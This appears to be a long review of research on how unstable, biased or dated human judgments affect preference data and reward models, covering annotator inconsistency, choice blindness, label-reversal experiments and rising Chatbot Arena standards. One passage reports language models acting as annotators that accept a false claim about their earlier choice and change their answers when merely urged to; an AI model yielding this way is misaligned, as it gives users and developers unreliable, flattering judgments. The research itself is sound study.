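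*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an old experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. Treated as preference data, those choices would score the rightmost pair nearly ln 4 = 1.39 above the identical leftmost pair, a larger gap than the one produced by the annotator's real preference for B.

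Developers can shuffle the answers to turn position bias into random noise. Wording is harder to shuffle because every annotator on a project usually reads the same instructions. If a phrase in those instructions pushes people towards longer answers, more labels will only make that bias look more certain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that even the wording of the question can shift people's choices. A constructed preference is therefore worth training on when the considerations that decided it would also matter to the user, and someone has to judge that using information outside the data.

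### What annotators mean by "helpful"

An annotator with a firm view can also answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third looks for advice the user can act on. These annotators may disagree about the nervous speaker's answers even if they would all want the same thing in her position.

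Psychologists who design tests call this missing property measurement invariance. A question has this property if it measures the same thing in every group that answers it. Otherwise, an average over the groups is misleading because it combines measurements of different things.

An annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" will probably give the same answer if asked again next week, so repeating the question won't reveal the misreading, and his consistency will make him look reliable. Researchers can instead look for questions that people from different groups answer differently even though they agree on related questions, a method called differential item functioning analysis. They can also interview annotators about how they understood the word.

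If annotators disagree because they want different things, one remedy is to train models for different users. If they only read the instructions differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions, perhaps by asking about accuracy and tone separately. But the more exactly a company defines "helpful", the more the label records whether the annotator applied that definition, and the less it records what the annotator would prefer. For roughly this reason, Kirk and colleagues gave their participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so each participant had to interpret "good" for themselves.

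### Searching two datasets for contradictions

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for direct evidence of unstable judgments in two public datasets. One was PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues built. Its participants typically held six conversations with language models. In each, they rated up to four models' answers to their opening message, then continued with their highest-scored model and rated two of its answers at a time. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see.

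The other dataset, *PluriHarms*, contains no answers. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 user prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). They used prompts rather than answers partly because safety filters usually act on prompts. Strictly, these ratings are judgments about requests, not preference data, but the worry about unstable judgments applies to them too.

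To find similar items, Ghafouri and colleagues used software that converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, where some prompts recur, and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where none do. They called a matched pair inconsistent if one person's scores for it differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

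They chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in people's scores, and describe a shift of that size as more than ordinary noise. But ordinary noise often produces shifts that large, since about a third of the values in a bell curve lie more than one standard deviation from the mean.

The PRISM figure of 19.9% has other problems. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the participant had scored two different answers to the same prompt, and different answers can deserve different scores. Only 65 pairs had the same prompt and the same answer. An appendix also gives a rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, from a pool of 43,933 pairs, but doesn't clearly explain how the two pools differ. The mean difference reported for the 683 pairs, 23.7 points, doesn't fit a rate of 19.9% either. If four fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the rest would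 have to differ by nearly 60 on average, but scores for the identical items that the researchers examined most closely differed by 35. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

### The 44 repeated items

For a stricter test, the researchers kept only the PRISM cases where one person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted these 44 cases by hand.

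| Category | Cases | An example and its scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting: 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 |

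It's hard to think of a view about the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" that would justify all three scores. But the researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and they don't report how many identical items got matching scores. The cases therefore show that large swings happen, but not how often.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories depend on interpretation. They classed a case as a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, went into that category, and they take the strong link between content and category as support for their scheme. But they used the content to decide the category, so some link was bound to appear. They also grant that an absent preference and a very unstable one can produce the same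 scores.

The slider may explain some of the swings. Kirk and colleagues concede that rating on a scale is more demanding than ranking and adds noise to each person's scores. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues publish include a score of exactly 50. That is a lot for a slider with a hidden number, and some participants may just have left it near the middle. The repeats were also close together, since the whole task took 70 minutes on average. Some identical answers may have appeared side by side, where a participant could easily have assumed that one was supposed to be better.

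Pairwise comparisons might hide much of this noise or be less affected by it. If the rival to the Kanye West answer deserved a 40, the participant would have preferred the neutral reply at either of her two scores.

The cases also give little support to the claim that people lack real preferences on questions of value, which is the claim that matters most for alignment. Only four of the 44 cases involved such questions, and the researchers classed none of them as a non-attitude. The non-attitudes all came from pleasantries and factual questions, where unreliable answers matter less to a developer.

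### The same request in different words

All 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that only three pairs make the same request in different words. In the other four, one prompt is worse. For example, one prompt asks how a school records pupils' grades and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on them, so a careful annotator should score the second one higher.

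In 106 cases, annotators scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. The headline rate counts every large difference as an inconsistency, whatever its direction, so these sensible judgments make up over two fifths of its 240 inconsistencies. The main text and appendix define the categories for these pairs differently, and only the appendix's definitions fit the total of 240. Annotators scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 cases, or 8%.

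The three equivalent pairs are a better test. Annotators' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Gaps that large occurred 5% of the time for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% for two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0.

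This is the paper's most persuasive evidence that wording changes people's judgments, and it also supports the view that people judge clear cases reliably. The reactor pair needs some caution. Its two versions differed by 15 points in average score, but one refers to rapidly increasing reactivity and the other to maximising power output, and annotators could reasonably have read the second as less hostile. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey with reworded items, in which about 13% of only 15 participants shifted by 15 points or more.

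### Whether inconsistent annotators are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that contradictory ratings don't cancel out as random errors mostly would, because less consistent annotators judge harm more leniently. They support this with another measure of inconsistency. For each annotator, they divided the variance of her scores on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance they would expect from the same number of her scores drawn at random. A ratio well below 1 means that her scores on that theme are much closer together than her scores in general.

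Annotators below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than those above it. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65.

Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 seed prompts, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and selected 150 prompts, favoring the middle of the range. No annotator rated the same prompt twice. The prompts within a theme differ by design, so an annotator who notices the differences will give widely spread scores.

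Suppose Ana and Ben both rate five prompts about self-harm, in order from mildest to worst, and each annotator's ratings have a variance of 1,100 across all the prompts they rated.

Ana: 85, 90, 90, 95, 100 (mean 92, variance 26, ratio 0.02)
Ben: 10, 30, 50, 80, 100 (mean 54, variance 1,064, ratio 0.97)

By this measure, Ana is highly consistent and Ben's preferences are weak or absent. But Ben may have read each prompt carefully while Ana reacted to the topic. Ana's average is higher because she gave high scores to the mild prompts, so a link between low ratios and strict judgments could arise without anyone having unstable views. Ghafouri and colleagues may still be right about some annotators, but to show it they would need to give annotators the same prompts more than once.

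The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves of the group, although the abstract describes them as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. Removing the more lenient half would raise the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

The paper's other main claim is that filtering reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 17 prompts are 11.3% of the 150 tested. Adding the 11 gives 18.7%, close to the published figure, but those reversals come from keeping the less consistent annotators. They also deliberately chose many borderline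 prompts, so an ordinary dataset should produce fewer reversals.

Even a real shift towards stricter verdicts wouldn't show that the stricter ones are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting labels in this way would improve a reward model. Their results are also partly reassuring for developers. The average annotator's ratio was significantly below 1, so most people gave prompts on the same theme more similar scores than chance would predict. There was also no separate cluster of bad annotators to remove.

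### Swapping the annotator's choice

Wu tested whether annotators noticed when the record of their choice was wrong. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each. After some choices, a new page showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to explain why. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

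Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Johansson and colleagues published the original experiment in 2005. It used photographs of faces, and people missed 87% of the swaps.

In one of Wu's cases, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

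The participants' explanations suggest that missing the swap often doesn't rule out a preference behind the first choice. In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation drew on the answer the person had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 42 it drew on the substituted answer, and in 71 it was too vague to trace. So people more often defended their original choice from memory than adopted the new one. Language models did most of this coding, and Wu checked the first round by hand.

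"Undetected" also covers people who noticed something and didn't object. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person's explanation explicitly said that this wasn't the answer they had chosen. Nine people who reported no swaps at the time described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that this makes no difference to training, because someone who notices and stays silent leaves the same corrupted label. But in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers, and the system stores the first click.

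People can also forget a choice they made for good reasons. A reader can prefer the clearer of two unfamiliar paragraphs and, a minute later, seeing only one of them, not remember whether it was the one they chose. The pairs may also have been close. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, though some of the disagreement could reflect different tastes. A direct test would show people the same pair again and see whether they make the same choice, which Wu lists as future work.

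The experiment is better evidence about explanations. In about a fifth of the swapped cases, people gave reasons for an answer they had just rejected. An annotator who is asked for his reasons may therefore make up plausible ones that played no part in his choice. Wu also cites studies in which a swap changed people's later choices of faces and their voting intentions. Believing they chose something can apparently lead people to prefer it, as one would expect if people construct their preferences.

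Language models used as annotators have their own version of this problem. Wu told 15 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that they had picked the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always objected, and the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu removed the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

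### Training on reversed labels

An experiment by Wu helps estimate how much accuracy a reward model loses when some labels express no preference. Wu took about 161,000 comparisons that Anthropic had published, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained two small reward models on the result. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which a reward model ranks the chosen answer higher. It fell by 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it fell by 17.4 points to roughly chance.

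The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with two billion. Wu concludes that developers who check only accuracy could miss serious damage.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. If people choose B with probability p and a share s of the labels is reversed at random, B wins with probability

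p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

With p = 0.75 and s = 0.3, that is 0.60. B still wins, so accuracy on this pair doesn't change, but the gap falls from 1.10 to 0.41. The gap halves when s is about 0.23, which is between Wu's two results.

A developer can correct for a uniformly smaller gap. The trained model's odds depend on exp(gap/β), so if every gap halves, halving the penalty β cancels the effect. Wu's models also changed in ways that adjusting β can't fix. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels, although some of that may be normal variation between training runs. As Wu reversed more labels, up to 30%, the smaller model's scores also became more closely correlated with answer length.

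To test how this affects a model's output, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the answer each reward model scored highest, and graded the selections with the reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. The top scores from the reward models trained on partly reversed labels still rose as the number of answers increased, as the highest score in a growing batch is bound to do. A developer watching only those scores would think the selection was working. No people judged the selected answers, so the results measure agreement with another reward model.

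Which pairs had their labels reversed mattered more than how many did. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference left the gap largely unchanged, while reversing the 30% with the smallest difference almost eliminated it. Annotators probably lack a preference mostly on close pairs. But an annotator with no preference picks at random and matches the original label about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every one of these labels. The result is therefore a better guide to the effect of a shared bias, such as picking the longer answer whenever two seem equally good, than to the effect of random choices.

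Richer statistical models could account for some of this. A developer can estimate a separate reliability for each annotator, or let some items be noisier than others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such tools exist but object that they treat all bad labels as noise that differs only in degree, when a missing preference calls for exclusion and a wording effect calls for a better question. The objection seems too strong for missing preferences, because a model in which reliability can fall to zero already represents answers that carry no information. It does hold for wording effects, because if every annotator read the same slanted question, no model of their errors can detect the slant from their labels.

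With only one label per pair, a developer can't tell an unreliable annotator from an unusual one, and most preference datasets don't contain the additional data needed. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5 to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeating items would catch annotators who answer at random, but it would miss those who consistently interpret "helpful" in their own way.

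## How the same people judge differently at different times

Suppose the annotator who picked answer B for the nervous speaker sees the same two answers three months later and picks A. The labels don't record why his choice changed. He may have made a random error, been in a different mood, started to apply a stricter standard, or changed his mind.

### Four causes of a changed label

Random error requires no change in the annotator at all. The Bradley–Terry model gives him a fixed chance p of choosing B each time, so the chance that two independent choices match is

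p² + (1 − p)².

Test–retest agreement is how often a person gives the same judgment when shown the same item again. Low agreement is weak evidence that preferences change, because random error also lowers it. Someone who chooses one response over another with probability 0.75 each time will contradict himself in three retests out of eight on average, even though his preference hasn't changed. If random error is the cause, agreement should be the same after ten minutes as after ten months, and the switches should run in both directions and fall mostly on pairs the person likes almost equally.

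An annotator's judgments may change because he is tired, bored, in a different mood or influenced by what he has just read. If so, they should shift with the hours he has worked or the material he has seen, and shift back after a rest.

If the rater's standard has risen, he still thinks B is the better answer, but he expects more of both. In spring he would have called either one acceptable, but by autumn he rejects both. His ratings of the same answers therefore drift downward, but he still ranks them in the same order.

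When an annotator changes his mind, his ranking reverses. For example, he may have come to think that anxious people do better with blunt advice. He should then prefer blunt answers for other anxious users too, and continue to do so. His agreement with his old labels should fall the more time passes between tests. Asking him why he switched would help less than one might expect, because people in Wu's choice-blindness experiment readily explained choices they hadn't made.

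The most useful test shows people the same pair again twice, once within minutes and once after weeks or months. When people change their choice within minutes, the cause is mostly error or lapses of attention. If they change it more often after the longer gap, one of the other explanations must account for the difference.

### Choosing between kidney patients

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest retest of moral comparisons among the recent studies. The researchers asked people recruited online which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The answers aren't strictly preference data, because patients aren't a system's outputs, but the task has the same form and the researchers trained models on the results.

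Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained, number of dependents, past violent crimes and drinking habits. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, on average about 45 hours apart. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the side on which each patient appeared, which made the repeats harder to recognise. Because the sides were shuffled, someone who tended to choose the patient on the left would look inconsistent.

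The repeated pairs varied in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest pairs, four features favoured each patient. In one of these, the first patient had waited nine years and had no violent convictions. The second had two violent convictions, but had more dependents and would gain 15 years of life instead of ten.

For each pair, Keswani and colleagues calculated a participant's response stability:

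response stability = times she gave her usual answer / times she saw the pair.

The score is the share of times a participant gave her usual answer to a repeated pair. Her usual answer is the one she gave more often, so the score runs from 0.5 to 1. The 404 participants in the analysis had each completed at least three sessions, so they saw every repeated pair at least six times. On average, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often on pairs with more trade-offs.

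These rates look lower than ordinary retest figures because they count departures from a person's usual answer, not mismatches between two of her answers. A person who gives her usual answer 80% of the time will match herself on only 68% of retests (0.8² + 0.2²), and one who gives it 94% of the time will match herself on 89%. Even someone answering by coin toss would depart from her more frequent answer only about 34% of the time over six showings. A rate of 20% on a hard pair is therefore more than halfway to guessing, while 6% on an easy pair is close to a firm view.

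Participants switched more often on pairs they found difficult and when their decisions drew on more features. Keswani and colleagues argue from this that the changes are more than random noise. The effect of difficulty is real and useful to know about, but random error could produce it, since the Bradley–Terry model already predicts more random switching on difficult pairs. The measures of difficulty and switching also overlap, because the researchers estimated difficulty from each participant's other answers. Someone who answers erratically gets small estimated weights, which make every pair look difficult for her.

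### Whether their way of deciding changed

Better evidence of change comes from comparing whole sessions. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's 60 answers from each session, then had the models from two sessions predict her choices on 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is the agreement between the two sets of predictions, corrected for chance:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

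If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the score is 0.35/0.5 = 0.70. A score of 1 means they agree on every pair.

Errors in 60 answers will make two fitted models differ even if the person decides in the same way both times, so imperfect agreement alone doesn't show that the person changed. Random error shouldn't grow with the time between sessions, so a drop in agreement over longer gaps would be better evidence. Model stability did fall as the gap widened, but only weakly, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even that may not be an effect of time, since the longest gaps always involve a participant's early sessions, when she was still getting used to the task.

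The researchers then divided the participants at the median on both kinds of stability. For each person, they trained a small neural network on some of the answers, using Bradley–Terry scores, and tested it on the rest. The error rate averaged 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the less stable half on both measures than for the 147 in the more stable half on both. A version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of 5 points but made more errors in every group. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because no model can predict more than 80% of a person's answers if she departs from her usual choice at random a fifth of the time.

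Models trained on a single session also tended to do worse on later questions. Among the least stable participants, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training. This rise was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the other. The most stable participants showed a smaller rise for three of the four sessions. Random error alone would have kept the error rate level, so the rise suggests some real change in participants' judgments within about a week.

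The evidence is weaker for the paper's finding that the least stable people kept revising the importance they gave to each feature. The measure adds up the changes since the first session, so it can only rise as the sessions go on.

The most stable participants did change in one clear direction, coming to rely more heavily on whichever feature mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have grown tired and looked only at the main feature to save effort, in which case a developer should trust the earlier answers. Or people may have worked out what they thought by making choices, in which case the later answers are better. The choices fit both explanations, and the researchers conclude that developers also need people's reasons.

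Consistent choices don't prove that someone has a considered view. Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. The most consistent people's ratings matched their choices least well, though the difference between groups was borderline. These people reported caring about more features than they seem to have used.

The study covered a period of days, whereas developers may use labels for years. Its participants were laypeople whose answers affected no real patients, and transplant doctors might judge more consistently. About two thirds of the people who passed the attention checks completed fewer than three sessions, so the analysis may also over-represent conscientious people.

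### A three-day retest on chatbot answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of when people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, includes a small retest that is closer to ordinary preference data. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they were judging for themselves rather than for an imagined user. Only one of the answers drew on their personal details.

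Ten people returned after three days and judged the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. We would expect that rate from people who give their usual answer 80% of the time, so it is in line with the harder kidney pairs.

Agreement was 73.9% when people had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Random error on close pairs would produce this pattern, but with 46 cases in the first group and 29 in the second, the 15-point difference could easily be chance. A move from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as a change, although it doesn't reverse the preference. Nobody repeated a pair within the same session, so the retest can't separate random error from the effects of anything that happened over the three days.

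The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the "much better" judgments, 291 of the 821 pairs. If the pattern holds in larger samples, the strength of a preference helps predict whether the person will repeat it, and developers discard that information when they reduce graded answers to a binary label.

The study describes its reward model's accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the 73.9% retest figure, but a model could exceed that figure if people switch between answers at random. Someone who randomly switches but favours one answer 85% of the time will give the same answer on about three quarters of retests, while a model that always predicted her favourite would be right 85% of the time.

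### Annotators under strain

Random switches mostly cancel out when a developer pools many labels, but the effects of a passing state may not if it affects many annotators in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that people who label distressing material for long periods come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional sympathy. An annotator who has spent the afternoon on messages about abuse might choose B for the nervous speaker because he needs some kindness himself.

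If annotators give a fraction f of the labels under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing B by δ, the average chance of choosing B rises by f × δ. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, it rises by three percentage points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift.

Shared conditions also reduce the information a large workforce provides. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply a standard formula from survey statistics, dividing the number of annotators by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group working together and ρ is the correlation between its members' judgments. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the average shift of three points, but it makes the shift harder to measure precisely.

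All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from annotators and present their work as a hypothesis with a method for auditing it. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers view violent or abusive material. They acknowledge that little direct evidence exists about people who compare chatbot answers.

The proposed method would look for judgments that drift during a session or as the share of distressing prompts rises, and for annotators who shift together when their working conditions change. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed steady after accounting for the topic, the model version and the instructions. These checks require timestamps and preferably a record of who gave each label, data that outsiders seldom have. The planned pilot study would instead measure how three versions of Tülu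 3 respond to 200 prompts. It could detect a more sympathetic style after preference training, but it couldn't trace that style to an annotator's state. This work therefore doesn't settle the question Lambert and colleagues asked in 2023 about what repetitive labelling does to people's judgments.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Much stronger evidence that people's standards change comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing AI models that is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

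*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It included only pairs in which neither model changed, because each was either a fixed, dated version from its developer or had public weights. Voters did keep bringing new prompts, however.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The overall share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in the early months and in 2024, and the share rose for every one of them. For the fourteen pairs combined, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

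Chen and colleagues explain the votes with a threshold model. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_A and q_B, and accepts an answer only if its quality reaches her threshold r. She votes "both are bad" if both qualities are below r, and otherwise picks the better answer. Suppose she puts A at 5 and B at 7. With a threshold of 6 she votes for B, and with a threshold of 8 she rejects both, although she thinks B is better in each case.

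She might also read more carefully, notice mistakes in both answers, and mark them down to 3 and 5. With her threshold still at 6, she would again reject both. Chen and colleagues count this as being pickier too, because we can't tell from the votes whether she raised her threshold or read more closely. After either change, an old verdict of "acceptable" would be a poor guide to a new one.

In 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, the share marked "both are bad" rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, or about 14 points over roughly seven months. The rankings did not shift in the same way. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, and the uncertainty allows for a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over the same period.

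The rise slowed to 1.63 points a month, but did not disappear, when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, topic and estimated difficulty of each prompt. On easy English prompts with a single exchange, it was 1.30 points a month. People may have asked harder questions as they learned what chatbots could do, and these measures could have missed some of that change because the data contain no prompt text. Chen and colleagues also found the rise when they compared only votes cast between changes to the site's interface.

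Across all models on the site, the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Yet a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. People judged both answers bad about as often, even though the models were much better, because they expected more of them.

### Whether the voters themselves changed

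Voters as a group can become harsher even if no individual does. Early visitors may have been forgiving enthusiasts, and the people who replaced them may have been sceptics from the start. To check whether individuals changed, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who returned over at least a month. These voters' use of "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month compared with their own earlier votes. Among those who judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30, although that estimate uses only 11,642 votes and is less precise.

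Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. Among voters' first recorded votes, the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points per month, presumably because later arrivals had used better chatbots elsewhere and expected more.

These tests are weakened by the way the site identified voters, which was by network address. One address can serve a whole household or office, and a person who votes from home and from work has two. An apparent change in one voter could therefore be a lenient person followed by a strict one, and an apparent newcomer could be a regular visitor on a new connection. The tests make it likely, but don't prove, that individuals became stricter. The case for dated labels holds either way, because later voters as a group judged the same models more harshly.

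Chen and colleagues also tested for a temporary effect, in which a voter who has just seen an excellent answer is disappointed by the next pair. Because the site picks the models, they could compare voters who had happened to see a strong model in the previous round with voters who hadn't. Seeing a strong model didn't make the next verdict harsher. This counts against a temporary effect of that kind and fits a standard that builds up slowly, but the comparison doesn't test for tiredness or mood.

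### Correcting old verdicts with unchanged models

If standards rise for all models together, a developer can measure the rise on some models and subtract it from the results for others. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 frequently judged models. For each one, they estimated how much harsher voters had become from month to month, using only pairs that didn't include that model. If voters rejected those pairs 8 points more often in July than in January, they subtracted 8 points from the model's July rejection rate.

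Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models showed a significant rise in "both are bad" judgments, and the average across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. A company watching those figures would have concluded that nearly all its unchanged models were getting worse. After the correction, the average fell to 0.19 points, and only three models still showed a significant rise.

The correction removes the shared rise whatever its cause, which is useful to a developer. But its success can't show that voters' standards caused the rise, because it would also remove the effect of harder prompts on every pair. Chen and colleagues suggest reusing fixed prompts with fixed answers as a stricter reference. They also warn against removing all of the drift, because users' needs may really have grown. The correction doesn't settle whether a system should meet the old standard or the new one.

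### Which labels go out of date

The Arena votes are evidence that not all preference data goes out of date. Comparisons between answers ranked the models in much the same way at the end of the 2024 data as at the beginning. In the threshold model, a rise in r alone should leave the ranking unchanged, because r applies to both answers and doesn't affect which one is better. Labels that say whether an answer is acceptable did go out of date quickly, so a developer who pools such labels from 2023 and 2024 mixes two standards. This affects thumbs-up buttons, ratings on a scale, and any rule that releases an answer only if it scores above a fixed number.

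The evidence for stable comparisons has limits. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months of 2023, though the votes were few and covered only a small early set of models. It then settled 4 to 6 points below its starting level. The flat trend in 2024 may also hide a small decline. Suppose the stronger model wins 67 of 100 decisive votes, and 20 of those votes later become "both are bad". If the 20 had been evenly split, the stronger model would now win 57 of the remaining 80, or 71%. A share that stayed at 67% would then mean that voters had become slightly worse at telling the models apart, or that their tastes had shifted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the share stays constant only if the lost votes resemble the ones that remain.

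A group's total can also stay the same while its members change sides. If 200 of 300 voters prefer one model, and later 60 of them switch while 60 of the others switch the opposite way, the result is still 200 to 100, even though 120 people changed their choice. The kidney comparisons show that individuals reverse their choices, and the Arena figures show that these reversals need not change a group's ranking. Old comparisons may therefore remain a good guide to which answer more people prefer, for a reward model that pools everyone's labels. A model meant to follow one person can't average over many people, so it is more vulnerable to changes in her preferences.

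Comparisons also stay accurate longer partly because a forced choice doesn't record whether either answer is good enough. A developer who collected only forced comparisons would have missed the rise in standards. Chen and colleagues propose asking both which answer in each pair is better and whether each is good enough, so that the developer can see when judgments of what is good enough start to change.

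## Judgments made before the consequences are known

Even an annotator whose standards never drift judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. This makes no difference for a spelling correction, but the value of advice depends on what happens afterwards, so a label on advice is partly a forecast.

Suppose Tom asks a chatbot to check an email to his manager and gets two answers. The email asks for a pay rise and mentions that a colleague in the same job earns more. Answer A tells him his case is strong, tidies the wording and encourages him to send it tonight. Answer B warns that quoting a colleague's salary may annoy his manager, and suggests waiting for his annual review and listing what he has achieved. Tom prefers A and sends the email. A week later, his manager has refused and his colleague is furious.

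| When Tom judges | What he knows | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same evening | How the two answers read | A | B |
| A week later | How A turned out | B | A |

Tom wanted a pay rise both times, so his two labels can conflict without a change in his preferences or standards. If 80 out of 100 people would choose A that evening but only 30 would choose it a week later, A's Bradley–Terry score is 1.39 (ln 4) above B's when estimated from the first set of labels and 0.85 below B's when estimated from the second.

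In Lang and colleagues' examples, an annotator could avoid being misled by inspecting the full record of what the agent did. That wouldn't have helped Tom, because his manager hadn't replied yet. A paid annotator is in an even worse position, since he never sends the email or hears what happened.

The later label is also incomplete. Tom knows how A turned out but has to imagine how B would have, and his manager might have refused him either way.

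### Rating the same answers two days later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected early and late judgments from eight people who used chatbots in their everyday lives. For two weeks, the participants ran a browser extension that recognised conversations on nine topics, including shopping, travel and homework. It asked them to rate the chatbot's response on five-point scales, then monitored their Gmail accounts. If an email on the same topic shared enough words with the conversation, the extension showed them the old exchange and asked whether they would now rate the response differently. A hotel confirmation might trigger this question after a conversation about where to go on holiday.

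The extension captured 182 conversations, most of them about homework. Participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

Most of the changes were unfavourable to the chatbot, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.045. Five independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 by chance about 23% of the time. The p-value for clarity was 0.068, although 29 independent falls and no rises would give a value far below 0.001. The test gives 0.068 for four people whose ratings all fell, so the researchers probably compared each participant's averages. That would be a sensible way to treat repeated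 ratings, but it means the evidence comes from a handful of people.

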